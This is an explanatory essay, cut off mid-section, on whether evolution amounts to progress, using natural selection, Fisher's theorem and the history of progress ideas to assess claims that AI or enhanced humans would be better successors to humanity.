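# Evolution as adaptation rather than progress: would successors to humanity be better or only different?

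## What is the difference between adaptation and progress?

In biology, evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. In everyday English the word also means progress, as when people call one attitude or one species "more evolved" than another. People combine the two senses when they claim that artificial intelligence (AI), or humans with abilities enhanced by technology, would be the next and higher stage of evolution.

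People make this claim about both machines and humans. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading developers think their technology has reached the singularity, which the outlet describes as the moment machines begin "accelerating their own evolution". Many of the experts in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection on how people might cope with AI, think AI could, if things go right, bring on "a new stage of human evolution". Some people go further and hold that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should welcome its taking over, a view called AI successionism. Below, "successor" means any intelligence, artificial or descended from humans, that would take over humanity's leading place.

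Adaptation is the process by which natural selection fits organisms to their environment, or a trait that this process has produced. Progress is lasting improvement in one direction, by a standard that measures something worth having. People who talk about a next stage of evolution assume that it has stages and that later ones are better. Biologists can observe adaptation, but whether it ever adds up to progress is an old dispute. The arguments are hard to follow without knowing how selection works.

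### How natural selection works

Charles Darwin used wolves to illustrate natural selection. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and long-legged parents tend to have long-legged pups. Long-legged wolves are faster, so they catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. In the 1970s the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (unequal reproduction).

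In this example, the make-up of the wolf population changes, but no individual wolf grows longer legs in order to run faster. This is easy to get wrong. *STEM and Non-STEM Misconceptions About Evolution* (Archila, Restrepo and colleagues, 2023) reports that 517 of 547 students starting a biology course at a university in Bogotá accepted, on a true-or-false questionnaire, the statement that evolution involves individuals changing in order to adapt.

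A little algebra shows how the spreading goes. Suppose a gene comes in two variants, A, which lengthens the legs, and a, which does not, and that every wolf carries two copies of the gene. Let p be the share of A among all the copies in the population and q the share of a, and let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of wolves with two, one and no copies of A. In the simplest model, the share of A in the next generation is

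p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

If one copy of A gives a wolf 5 percent more offspring and two copies give it 10 percent more, A rises from 1 percent of the population to about 1.05 percent after one generation and to half after roughly 95. If instead wolves with one copy do best, and wolves with two copies or none do equally badly, A settles at one half. The population then stops changing, even though selection continues in every generation.

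Lewontin's conditions don't cover every case of natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a variant that breeds twice as fast will spread even if each parent leaves no more offspring than its rivals. But the conditions contain no goal or direction, and nothing in them corresponds to "higher". They also aren't limited to genes or flesh, which is why philosophers have asked whether the same theory covers the spread of ideas or the cells of the immune system, and why someone might ask the same about software.

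### Fitness and adaptation

Fitness is how well a type of organism reproduces relative to its competitors in a given environment. It differs from health or strength, because a frail type that breeds fast can be fitter than a sturdy, long-lived one that breeds slowly. In *Values in evolutionary biology*, De Cesare (2022) reviews attempts to define fitness. Counting offspring is the obvious measure, but a well-equipped animal may be unlucky and leave none. One proposal instead defines fitness as a tendency, so that X is fitter than Y in environment E if X is disposed to leave more offspring there than Y. Critics reply that nobody can measure such a tendency without counting offspring. Under either definition, a claim about fitness must specify the competitor and the environment.

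Since 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks where their food, glucose, is scarce. Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that after 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 percent fitter than its ancestor. That figure measures fitness in the flask and doesn't show how the same bacteria would do in a gut.

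The flask, the glucose and the competing bacteria together make up the selection environment, meaning everything that determines which variants spread. An adaptation, such as the polar bear's thick coat, suits an organism to its selection environment and can lose its value when that environment changes. A teaching page from Southern Illinois University compares adaptation to an iceberg, which rises and falls with sea level. The iceberg always moves toward the surface, but that movement isn't progress.

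Not every trait is an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains that chance shifts in small populations, limits on how bodies develop, and historical accident also shape organisms, though biologists disagree about how much. So the fact that a trait exists, or has lasted, does not show that it was ever useful.

### Fins, legs and fins again

The ancestors of whales had fins, then legs, then fins again. The first four-limbed vertebrates began to live on land about 375 million years ago, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Did Whales Evolve?*. Their limbs came from the paired fins of lobe-finned fish. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* (Bayramov, Mednikov and Zaraisky, 2026) describes how the bony rays of the fin disappeared while the inner skeleton grew into a jointed limb with digits. Some of this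 may have happened before the animals left the water, in which case limbs with digits were useful in the shallows before they were useful on land.

The return of whales' ancestors to water is among the best-documented transitions in the fossil record. *From Land to Water* (Thewissen, Cooper, George and colleagues, 2009) begins with *Indohyus*, the closest known fossil relative of whales, a cat-sized hoofed animal that looked rather like a tiny deer. Its limb bones had unusually thick walls. The marrow cavity took up only 42 percent of the thighbone's thickness, compared with more than 60 percent in most mammals. Such heavy bones make running harder but work as ballast for a wading animal. The earliest whales, about 50 million years ago, looked like long-nosed wolves and waded in shallow streams. *Ambulocetus*, around a million years younger, was the size of a large sea lion, with short, strong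 legs and big feet, and probably ambushed its prey much as a crocodile does. By about 41 million years ago, some whales had flippers, a tail fluke, and hind legs too small to carry them on land.

In *Evolution or Progress?*, Neiblum argues that the whale lineage made progress neither when it left the water nor when it returned. The example is a good one, though "back to fins" needs qualifying, because whales did not become fish again. They breathe air, nurse their young and have finger bones in their flippers, and their embryos begin to grow hind limbs before losing them. The lineage returned to the water with a body that its time on land had permanently changed. That counts against picturing evolution as a ladder that animals climb up and down, but it leaves open whether anything else in the history of life has accumulated.

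### Change, trend, improvement and progress

Much of the disagreement over evolutionary progress comes from confusing several ideas. The paper *Evolutionary Progress* argues that paying closer attention to words like "direction" and "improvement" would settle a large part of it, if not all.

Change is any difference between earlier and later. Among early whales, for example, *Remingtonocetus*, which probably lived in a muddy bay, had very small eyes, while the protocetids, a group more often found in clearer water, had large ones. A trend is change that continues in one direction. Whales' nostrils were at the tip of the snout in the earliest species and further back in the protocetids, and they are on the forehead between the eyes in modern whales. We can describe this trend by measuring a series of dated skulls, without judging whether a blowhole is good to have.

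Calling a change an improvement involves judging it to be for the better by a stated standard, such as speed or accuracy on a test. Whales came to hear better under water, partly through a pad of fat that carries sound from the lower jaw to the ear. This was an improvement in underwater hearing, but over the same period the lineage became steadily worse at walking. De Cesare (2026) defends this local use of the word in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, arguing that biologists can properly speak of organisms getting better when they mean better adapted to their current conditions.

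Progress requires more than that. The improvement has to last and keep to one direction, and the standard has to measure something worth having. CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, from a research center on human origins, likewise divides the concept into a descriptive part (there has been change in a direction) and an evaluative part (the change was for the better). It also shows that how organisms rank depends on the standard. Bacteria rank above humans in self-sufficiency, because they can make all their own components while humans depend on other organisms. But humans rank higher in how well they gather and use information, which CARTA counts among the most meaningful criteria.

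Neiblum defines progress more strictly, as movement toward an ideal such as literacy or justice. Evolution has no ideals, so under this definition it cannot be progress, whatever its results. But a thing can get steadily better without anyone aiming at it, and the looser definition used here leaves room to find out whether life has done so.

### Four meanings of "better"

"Better" needs the same care, because people who compare humans with possible successors use it in at least four ways.

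"Better" can mean fitter. In this sense, saying that a weed is better than an orchid on a given roadside means only that the weed leaves more descendants there.

"Better" can also mean more capable, as in able to do something faster, more accurately or over a wider range. Capability always concerns some task, and a creature can outperform others at one task and do worse than them at another. Neiblum points out that the mantis shrimp has twelve types of color receptor, compared with three in humans, though eagles are usually named as the animal that sees best.

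Fitness is a poor guide to how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A trait that leads to more offspring will spread even if it makes its bearers' lives shorter or more painful. Capability is not much of a guide either, since a pocket calculator beats any mathematician at long division and nobody concludes that the calculator has a better life.

Last, "better" can mean morally better, such as more just, kinder or more honest. People know from experience with one another that cleverness does not guarantee moral goodness.

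These meanings also differ in how far evidence can settle a claim. De Cesare reports a distinction that the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg and the biologist Daniel McShea draw between instrumental and intrinsic value. An electron microscope is better than a light microscope for seeing very small details, and anyone can test that. Biologists can likewise test whether a thick coat keeps a bear warm, and whether warmth helps it survive and reproduce. But Rosenberg and McShea argue that science cannot show that survival and reproduction are good in themselves. Claims that something is "fitter" or "more capable" can therefore be tested once the environment or the task is specified. Claims about better lives and better conduct have testable parts too, such as how much pain a creature feels or how often it deceives, but they also rest on a view of what matters.

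### The successor argument and the opposite argument

We can now use these distinctions to state the claim about the next stage of evolution as an argument. Few people state it in full, which may be partly why people find it persuasive.

1. Evolution has produced ever higher forms of life.
2. AI or enhanced humans would continue that line.
3. So AI or enhanced humans will be higher than present-day humans.
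4. What is higher is better.
5. What is better should take over.

If all five hold, AI or enhanced humans should take humanity's place. The opposite argument starts from the denial of the first step.

1. Evolution is not progress; it only fits organisms to particular environments.
2. AI or enhanced humans would be one more outcome of evolution.
3. So successors could only be different from humans, never better.

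Fossils, family trees and experiments can help determine whether evolution has produced ever higher forms, but only once "higher" is defined as something measurable, such as body size, number of cell types or brain size. The evidence also has to include the lineages that stayed simple or became simpler, because a list of successive record-holders will always show an increase.

Whether successors would "continue the line" depends on how they come about. For AI systems, it depends on whether variants arise, whether new systems inherit traits from old ones, and what determines which systems people copy and keep. For enhanced humans, it depends on whether the changes pass to children and whether parents, engineers or differences in reproduction select them. Both arguments rely on successors continuing the line, so evidence that deliberate design differs from evolution in some important way would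 weaken both.

The third step of the successor argument is a forecast, so it needs a reason to think that whatever produced the earlier trend is still at work and would also act on the successors. By 50 million years ago, the ancestors of whales had had legs for more than 300 million years. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected their descendants to keep their legs, but whales lost their hind legs and their front legs became flippers.

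Observation gives less support to the next step, "what is higher is better". This step must use one of the four meanings of "better" throughout, and an argument that begins with fitness or capability and ends with moral worth has switched meanings. Philosophers also hold that no conclusion about what is good or right follows from facts alone, which they call the is-ought gap, so the argument needs a premise about value. The last step, that a better successor should take over, belongs to ethics and politics. It depends on what the present inhabitants are owed, who may decide for them, and moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count for their own sake. Someone could accept that a successor would be better in all four senses and still deny that it should take over.

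Evidence about the history of life bears on the first premise of the opposite argument, as it does in the successor argument. To assess the conclusion, we must also ask whether the lack of a general upward trend in a process means that no two of its products can differ in worth. Neiblum writes that traits may be "just different", or better and worse only in particular environments, yet holds that humans make progress toward goals they choose for themselves.

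## How did evolution come to be seen as progress?

People ranked living things from low to high for about two thousand years before anyone had a worked-out theory of how species change. The belief that humanity as a whole improves over time is much younger. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, among writers who cared mainly about knowledge, schools and laws. The first of these writers thought that plants and animals did not progress. In the nineteenth century, naturalists and philosophers combined the belief in human progress with the older ranking of living things.

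### The scale of nature

Aristotle ranked animals partly by how they reproduce. He put animals that bear live young above those that lay eggs, and he put insects lower still because he thought they produced only a grub. Medieval scholars extended the ranking into a single scale of nature that ran from minerals through plants, beasts and humans to the angels, with God at the top. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy*, an overview for general readers, traces the idea that all reality forms a hierarchy of perfection to the late Neoplatonists, followers of Plato in late antiquity.

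Believers thought God had given each kind of creature a permanent place on the scale, so worms would always produce worms. "Higher" meant closer to God, so they needed no further argument that higher was better. Anyone who keeps the ranking without the theology needs another reason to think that higher is better.

The Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola made an exception for humans. In *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, he imagined that God had filled every place in the world before making Adam, and so gave Adam no fixed nature and let him choose one. Adam could sink to the level of the brutes or "be reborn into the higher forms, which are divine". Pico wrote the speech in 1486 to introduce nine hundred theses he wanted to defend in Rome, and the ascent he had in mind was a scholar's, from moral philosophy through logic and the study of nature to theology. Each person makes this ascent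 alone. The ranks themselves do not change, and the children of someone who reaches the top start again from the middle.

### Turgot and Condorcet

On December 11, 1750, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a 23-year-old theology student who later ran France's finances, gave a lecture at the Sorbonne, *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*, that presented progress as collective. He began by arguing that each generation of plants and animals only repeats the one before, while human history doesn't repeat itself in this way because speech and writing let people pass on what they have learned. Each generation inherits a stock of knowledge and adds its own discoveries.

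He also tried to explain why some societies add to the stock of knowledge faster than others. He argued that farming feeds more people than it employs, which allows towns and trades to grow and gives some people the leisure to study. He thought progress stalls where people treat existing knowledge as complete. His examples were Egypt and India, where priestly families guarded the old doctrines, and China, where emperors regulated what scholars learned. He thought even war could help, by mixing peoples and their ideas. He concluded that humanity "marches always, although slowly, towards still higher perfection".

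His own survey fits that sentence badly. He saw only general decay from the age of Augustus to the fall of Rome, and he described medieval Europe as ignorant, violent and poor. He replied that the Church had preserved ancient learning and that Arab scholars had extended mathematics and chemistry. This is a fair defense of the claim that knowledge survives and accumulates, but a much weaker defense of the claim that people become gentler or happier.

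The mathematician Condorcet took inspiration from Turgot and went further. He wrote his history of the human mind during the Terror, the most violent phase of the French Revolution, and died in prison in 1794, a year before the book appeared. In its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he hoped that inequality between nations would disappear, that equality within each nation would grow, and that human beings themselves would improve.

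He argued that advances in science let teachers prove more truths in less time, and that better teaching then speeds up science. A young man leaving school, he wrote, might know more mathematics than Newton had discovered. He expected pension funds based on life tables to protect workers, widows and orphans from ruin, and equal rights for women to make families happier and education general. He traced crimes and vices to bad laws, bad institutions and mistaken ideas of self-interest, so he expected better laws and wider knowledge to make people morally better too. This last claim is the weakest, since a person can understand that an act harms others and do it anyway.

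Condorcet, in *Progress of the Human Mind*, also promised to show that nature "has set no term to the perfection of human faculties". He was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. He distinguished two meanings of "indefinite" improvement, using the length of life as his example. Suppose that people live 40 years on average. If each century closes a tenth of the gap between the current average and 100, then after n centuries the average is

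L = 100 − 60 × 0.9ⁿ

which rises forever but never reaches 100. If each century instead adds six years, the average is

L = 40 + 6n

which eventually passes any number one cares to name. After three centuries the two laws give about 56 and 58 years, and after twenty centuries about 93 and 160. Condorcet admitted that nobody yet knew which kind of law human improvement follows. Early gains, however steady, cannot settle the matter.

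In both men's accounts, people make progress by discovering things, writing them down, teaching them and changing their institutions. Unlike a gene under natural selection, knowledge can spread without anyone having more children than anyone else. At the end of his account, Condorcet also conjectured from breeds of domestic animals that parents might pass on improved strength and sharper senses. He thought it probable that education could improve the bodily basis of intellect and moral feeling, and that children would then inherit the improvement. Such inheritance of traits gained during life doesn't involve selection.

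He condemned European slavery and conquest, yet he predicted that some "savage" peoples would dwindle and "wholly disappear" as civilized nations advanced. He saw their disappearance as a result of progress, not a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* notes that neither he nor Turgot rigorously defined human well-being, which made it easy to count a gain in knowledge as a gain in everything.

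### Two early objections

Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed with Turgot about the facts but drew a gloomier conclusion. In *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1754), he wrote that an animal becomes all it will ever be within a few months, and that its species is the same after a thousand years as it was in the first. Only humans have what he called the faculty of self-improvement. But he feared it was the source of all human misfortunes, since it had produced errors and vices along with discoveries and had made man a tyrant over himself and nature.

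As part of his case, he argued that a man who owns an axe no longer learns to break thick branches with his bare arms, and that a man with a ladder climbs trees less nimbly. If a civilized man and a savage fought naked and unarmed, he thought, the savage would win. His evidence was poor, because he relied on travelers' tales and said openly that his state of nature was hypothetical. He also doubted that medicine lengthened life, a doubt that was more plausible in 1754 than it is now. But his logical point still holds. If humans can accumulate changes, they can accumulate bad ones, so an account of how they change does not show that they change for the better.

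In *Another Philosophy of History for the Education of Mankind* (1774), the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder accused historians such as Hume and Voltaire of judging every century by the standards of their own. He wrote that the ancient Egyptians look slavish and superstitious beside the Greeks, but they had a loyalty and calm that the Greeks lacked, and neither people could have had its virtues without its faults. He argued that people's happiness depends on what they need and want, which varies with place and time. Every nation therefore has its center of happiness within itself, "as every ball has its center of gravity", and comparing them is futile.

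This is an early version of the argument that successors could only be different, applied to peoples instead of species. Yet Herder still believed in development. He wrote that the Greeks built on the Egyptians and the Romans on the Greeks, as a tree grows or a stream widens, and he saw a divine plan in the sequence. In his view, a young man has grown but is no happier than a contented child. Herder thus accepted that something can accumulate through history while individuals' happiness stays the same. His argument is also narrower than it first appears. If two peoples want different things, it may be impossible to say which is happier, but we can still say which knows more astronomy or has more slaves.

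### Lamarck and Spencer

Turgot had made living nature the standard example of something that does not progress, but in 1809 the French zoologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck published a theory that it does. He proposed that living things have a built-in tendency to become more complex, so each line of descent moves up a series from the simplest organisms toward the most elaborate. He used a second process to explain why real animals don't fit neatly into a single series. Circumstances make animals use some organs more and others less, the organs grow or shrink accordingly, and the young inherit these changes.

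If every line of organisms climbs toward greater complexity, there should be no simple ones left. Lamarck answered that nature keeps producing new ones from nonliving matter, so a worm alive today belongs to a line that started up the old scale of nature recently, and a mammal to one that started long ago. His theory depended on life continually arising afresh, an assumption that Louis Pasteur badly damaged in the 1860s by showing that sterilized broth stayed free of microbes as long as dust could not reach it. Later biologists also found no sign of a built-in tendency to climb. They think simple organisms persist because being simple works well enough where they live.

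The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted a single law that applied to everything. He published his essay "Progress: Its Law and Cause", which the anthology *Evolution Before Darwin* includes, in 1857, two years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Spencer started from embryology. A seed or an egg begins nearly uniform and develops into many different tissues and organs. He claimed to find the same change from uniform to varied in the history of the Earth and of life, and in government, industry, language and art. He attributed this change to every force having more than one effect. When two bodies collide, they change course, but the collision also makes a sound, disturbs the air and produces heat. Effects therefore multiply, and things become more varied.

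Spencer said that to understand progress, we should study the changes apart from human interests. That is a reasonable way to study a trend, but an increase in the number of parts is not in itself progress. The philosopher G. E. Moore later criticized him for treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Spencer also used his law to rank human groups, claiming that Europeans' limb proportions were less like those of apes than Papuans' were.

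Spencer also changed the mechanism of progress. In an 1852 essay on population, he had argued that the pressure of numbers forces people to become more skillful and intelligent, that those who cannot keep up tend to die early, and that the survivors are "the select of their generation". In Spencer's account, the want and early death that Condorcet had hoped to abolish helped to bring about progress.

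### Darwin's two minds

Charles Darwin distrusted this way of talking early on. In an 1837 notebook he called it absurd to speak of one animal as higher than another. He observed that people rank animals by intellect, but a bee would no doubt rank them by instinct. Robert Chambers's popular 1844 book, *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, presented life's history as an ascent to humanity. In his copy, Darwin reminded himself never to use the words "higher" and "lower". He also rarely used the word "evolution", which suggested the unfolding of a plan.

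In the *Origin* (1859), Darwin wrote that the inhabitants of each period have beaten their predecessors in the race for life and are to that extent "higher in the scale of nature". Near the end of the book he predicted that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". In the final paragraph he wrote that famine and death lead to the most exalted result anyone could conceive of, "the production of the higher animals".

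Some of this can be read as a modest claim. Darwin noted that European plants and animals were spreading quickly in New Zealand, while hardly any New Zealand species had established themselves in Europe. In that sense, he wrote, British species may be called higher, though he added that the most skillful naturalist could not have predicted the outcome by examining the two sets of species. "Higher" here means more successful in competition in a given place, which is a claim about fitness. A long series of such successes leads to perfection only if the same qualities win every time, and Darwin gave no proof that they do. He said he expected perfection because selection works only for the good of each being, but a trait can spread without doing its bearers any good.

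Darwin grew more cautious when questioned. In later editions of the *Origin* he added that natural selection does not necessarily include progressive development, and asked what a microbe or a worm would gain from being highly organized. In 1872 he told the American paleontologist Alpheus Hyatt that, after long reflection, he did not believe in any innate tendency toward progress. This ruled out Lamarck's built-in drive toward higher forms but was compatible with Darwin's own belief that competition had tended to raise the level of organization. He never entirely gave up that belief.

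### From machines to transhumanism

The idea that machines might be the next to rise appeared within four years of the *Origin*. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had read Darwin's book soon after arriving in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper on June 13, 1863. Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) that Butler noted machines had developed far faster than plants or animals, and concluded that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought this might be comfortable, since the machines would need people to feed and repair them, but then he imagined machines that could reproduce without help. The letter, which is at least half a joke, ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. Butler called the successors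 superior but did not think humanity should make way for them.

Samuel Butler kept changing his mind about machines. In 1865 he treated them as extra limbs that speed up human evolution. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them. Many flowers need bees to reproduce, he argued, and nobody denies that they reproduce. He also worried that machines were living off humanity's preference for material comfort, and that they might protect the weak so well that human bodies would degenerate, a Darwinian version of Rousseau's complaint that tools like the axe weaken the body.

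Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall described the process more exactly to a discussion club in Cambridge. In his account, which Taylor and Dorin quote, a machine makes others like itself with slight accidental variations, and those best suited to their surroundings get fuel most easily and run longest. The account includes all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The process favors machines that get fuel easily, and Marshall did not say that the survivors would be wiser or kinder.

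Some science fiction writers praised the idea of machines as humanity's evolutionary successors. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), one of the last two humans is comforted that this is the end of man but "not the end of evolution", because the machines will go on in "a better flesh", free of sickness and decay. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) presents the machines' takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution, but as a warning.

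The physicist J. D. Bernal made the case in nonfiction in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He proposed replacing the body piece by piece until only the brain remained, in a protective cylinder with mechanical senses and limbs, and then connecting brains to one another. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and he argued that mechanical man continues organic evolution even though he seems to break with it. Bernal expected many people to refuse. He thought humanity might split in two, with the altered humans leaving the Earth to the others as a well-run human zoo. This prediction matters more than the engineering because it raises the question of what the unaltered are owed.

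Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, believed that evolution was heading toward a goal. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, that human thought now forms a layer around the planet, and that this layer is converging on a final unity in God, which he called the Omega Point. The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson dismissed such theories as theology rather than biology. The growth of brains in some fossil lineages doesn't show where the universe is going.

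The biologist Julian Huxley admired Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English translation, though he did not share Teilhard's Christianity. Huxley also proposed a biological criterion of progress. In his essay "Transhumanism" (1957), he wrote that humanity has in effect become managing director of evolution, whether it wants the job or not. He argued that it should explore what human beings could become, and that it might then reach a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a *Homo erectus* population that lived in China several hundred thousand years ago. Yet he defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and in this essay he relied chiefly on knowledge and better social conditions, which put him closer to Condorcet than to Bernal. But Huxley was also a committed eugenicist, and elsewhere he advocated improving the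 human stock by controlling who has children.

### Two historians on the connection

In *Progress Unchained* (2021), the historian Peter Bowler separates two ideas of progress. In the first, history moves through a fixed order of stages toward a goal, much as an embryo grows into an adult. In the second, progress branches, depends on unforeseeable innovations, and has no final stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between Hegel, who thought history had to advance through set stages toward freedom, and Kant, who on its reading held only that people could achieve freedom if they reasoned well and built good institutions.

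Some thinkers continued to see evolution as progress toward a goal after others had come to see it as open-ended. *The Idea of Progress* argues that Bacon and Descartes had discredited purposes in nature so thoroughly that nineteenth-century naturalists had to think of progress as open-ended. Darwin's branching tree fits this account, but in 1884 the Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli was still proposing an "inner perfecting principle", and Teilhard's Omega Point is clearly a goal. The distinction matters for claims that AI or enhanced humans would be the "next stage" of evolution, because a next stage requires a fixed sequence. If progress is open-ended, they might be an advance by some standard, but they would not be the next step in such a sequence.

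Michael Ruse, a philosopher and historian of biology, argued in *Monad to Man* (1996) that the idea of evolutionary progress lasted so long among biologists because they took it from society. People who believed that knowledge and civilization were advancing read the same advance into the history of life, then cited that history as proof that advance was natural. Spencer is his clearest case. Ruse argued that this borrowing kept evolutionary biology from looking like a mature science, and that twentieth-century biologists, wanting professional respect, removed progress from their technical papers, though many still believed in it. He expected the belief to persist because scientists see their own field progressing and readily apply the idea to organisms.

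TalkOrigins gives a compatible account, in which the architects of modern evolutionary theory, with exceptions such as Huxley, quietly dropped the idea of progress in the 1940s, and working biologists had abandoned it by the 1970s. These dates are a little too neat, since as late as 1970 Stephen Jay Gould, who became the best-known opponent of evolutionary progress, wrote that most major groups of animals had a history of mechanical improvement.

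Reviewers accepted more of Ruse's history than of his explanation. The philosopher Ron Amundson agreed that Ruse had shown a close link between evolution and progress, but found it debatable that embarrassment over the link had shaped the science. The biologist Michael Ghiselin complained that Ruse had neglected contrary evidence, and noted that Ruse's own ideal of a maturing science assumes a kind of progress. Even if Ruse is right about the motives, a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. Victorian biologists may have seen progress in the fossils because they wanted to, but their wishes don't affect whether the fossils show it.

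## Does natural selection make organisms better over time?

Darwin expected natural selection to carry living things toward perfection, but he did not prove that it would. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a theorem linking selection to rising fitness, which looked like such a proof. Fisher ranked it with the second law of thermodynamics (Grafen, 2020, *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*). The theorem is true, but for about forty years biologists thought it proved more than it did.

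### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Under the theorem, the rise in a population's average fitness due to natural selection equals the population's genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values are spread, and is calculated as the average of their squared distances from the mean. Genetic variance is the part of that spread that parents pass on to their offspring.

Suppose half of a population of microbes leave an average of 1.0 descendants each per generation and the other half leave 1.1. The population's average fitness is then 1.05, with a variance of 0.0025. After one generation, the faster breeders make up 52.4 percent of the population, and average fitness has risen by 0.0024. *Host–parasite coevolution* gives a form of the theorem in which this rise equals the variance divided by the average fitness, and 0.0025 divided by 1.05 is 0.0024.

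Variance cannot be negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that this gives selection a fixed direction, toward whatever helps individuals leave more descendants. But once the slower microbes have died out, the variance is zero, and average fitness stops rising until a mutation introduces a new difference.

The calculation is harder for species with many interacting genes, because a gene can help in one combination and harm in another. Fisher dealt with this by defining a gene's average effect, which is the average change in fitness when one variant of the gene is swapped for another in each member of the population in turn. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) points out that Fisher's term for natural selection lets gene frequencies change but holds average effects constant. In a real population the average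 effects change too, because each gene now occurs alongside different genes and its bearers face different rivals.

Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, recounts that nearly everyone overlooked this restriction and took the theorem to mean that a population's average fitness never falls. When mathematical models showed that it can fall, many concluded that Fisher's result held only in special cases. George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 then worked out what Fisher had meant. Fisher measured the effect of selection against the conditions of a single moment. He counted any change in those conditions as a change in the environment, even if selection had caused it by making competitors stronger.

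Fisher expected the gain from selection and the worsening of the environment to nearly cancel. A population that grew forever would overrun the world, and one that shrank forever would vanish, so average growth has to stay close to zero over long periods. Ten pages after the theorem he wrote a fuller equation, which Grafen has revived:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, measured as the birth rate minus the death rate. W is the genetic variance in fitness, which is the gain from selection. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates. M/C is the effect of crowding, where C is a constant. If W and D are equal, M moves to zero and stays there, however large W is. So selection can be strong in a population whose members reproduce no faster than their ancestors did.

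Many mathematical geneticists accept the theorem but doubt that it matters much to biology, because it covers only part of the change in fitness. Grafen replies that Darwin's claim was about selection, so stating it exactly requires separating the effect of selection from everything else. That is a good defense of the theorem as biology, but it doesn't make the theorem evidence of progress, since the part of the change it leaves out may be as large as the part it covers.

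### Fitter than before but no better off

The biologist Hanna Kokko describes a puzzle that a bright student might run into. Selection raises fitness, and textbooks often equate fitness with population growth. Sharks, ginkgoes and bacteria have been evolving since the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago, so they should now multiply far faster than they did then. Nobody believes this. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, resolves the puzzle with an equation that Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin published in 1992:

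W′|E′ − W|E = (W′|E − W|E) + (W′|E′ − W′|E)

W is the average fitness of an old type of organism, and W′ is the average fitness of the new type that replaces it. E is the environment when nearly every organism belongs to the old type, and E′ is the environment once the new type has taken over. The left side is the change that an observer would measure in the population from before the replacement to after it.

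The term (W′|E − W|E) compares the fitness of the new type with that of the old one in the old environment. Fisher's theorem covers this part, which is positive whenever selection spreads the new type. The term (W′|E′ − W′|E) compares the new type's fitness in the environment it has created with its fitness in the environment it invaded. This is usually negative, because the weaker rivals have gone and each individual now competes with others as good as itself.

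In Kokko's example, limited resources keep a population at two million, starting with a million each of an old type and a new type. After one round of competition, there are 1,259,260 of the new type and 740,740 of the old. Each new individual has left 1.26 descendants on average and each old one 0.74, so the new type is 70 percent fitter. If that advantage stays the same, fewer than 10,000 of the old type remain after ten rounds, and the last of them disappears after about 28. The population is still two million, so each organism leaves one descendant on average, as the old type did before the new one appeared.

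The equation accounts for this. A rare newcomer among the old type would leave about 1.7 descendants while its neighbors left one each, so the first bracket is +0.7. Once the new type has taken over, each individual leaves only one, so the second bracket is −0.7 and the total is zero.

A 70 percent advantage is also compatible with quite different changes in population size. The old type might double to two million while the new one grows to 3.4 million, or the old type might stay at one million while the new one reaches 1.7 million. The percentage compares one type with the other and doesn't measure whether the population as a whole is thriving.

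Fisher's phrase "deterioration of the environment" mostly refers to competitors. Superior competitors spread and inferior ones rarely do, so conditions tend to get worse for any given type. Kokko thinks the phrase has caused much of the confusion because it suggests droughts or pollution, and she has seen reviewers object that environments improve as often as they decline.

### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

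To separate the two brackets in practice, researchers need to bring the old type back, which Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* allows. Every day, his team moves one percent of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample. The bacteria revive when thawed, so descendants can compete directly with their ancestors. A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor form red colonies and the other white, and the researchers count both.

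The team defines fitness as the ratio of the two strains' growth rates during this competition. A strain with a fitness of 1.7 doubles 1.7 times for each doubling of its rival. If a mixed culture starts with equal numbers and grows a hundredfold, the evolved strain doubles about 7.5 times and the ancestor about 4.4 times, leaving roughly eight evolved cells for every ancestral one. Higher fitness in competition doesn't mean that the evolved bacteria are more numerous when grown alone. Kokko points out that, when grown separately, evolved populations from this experiment produced fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

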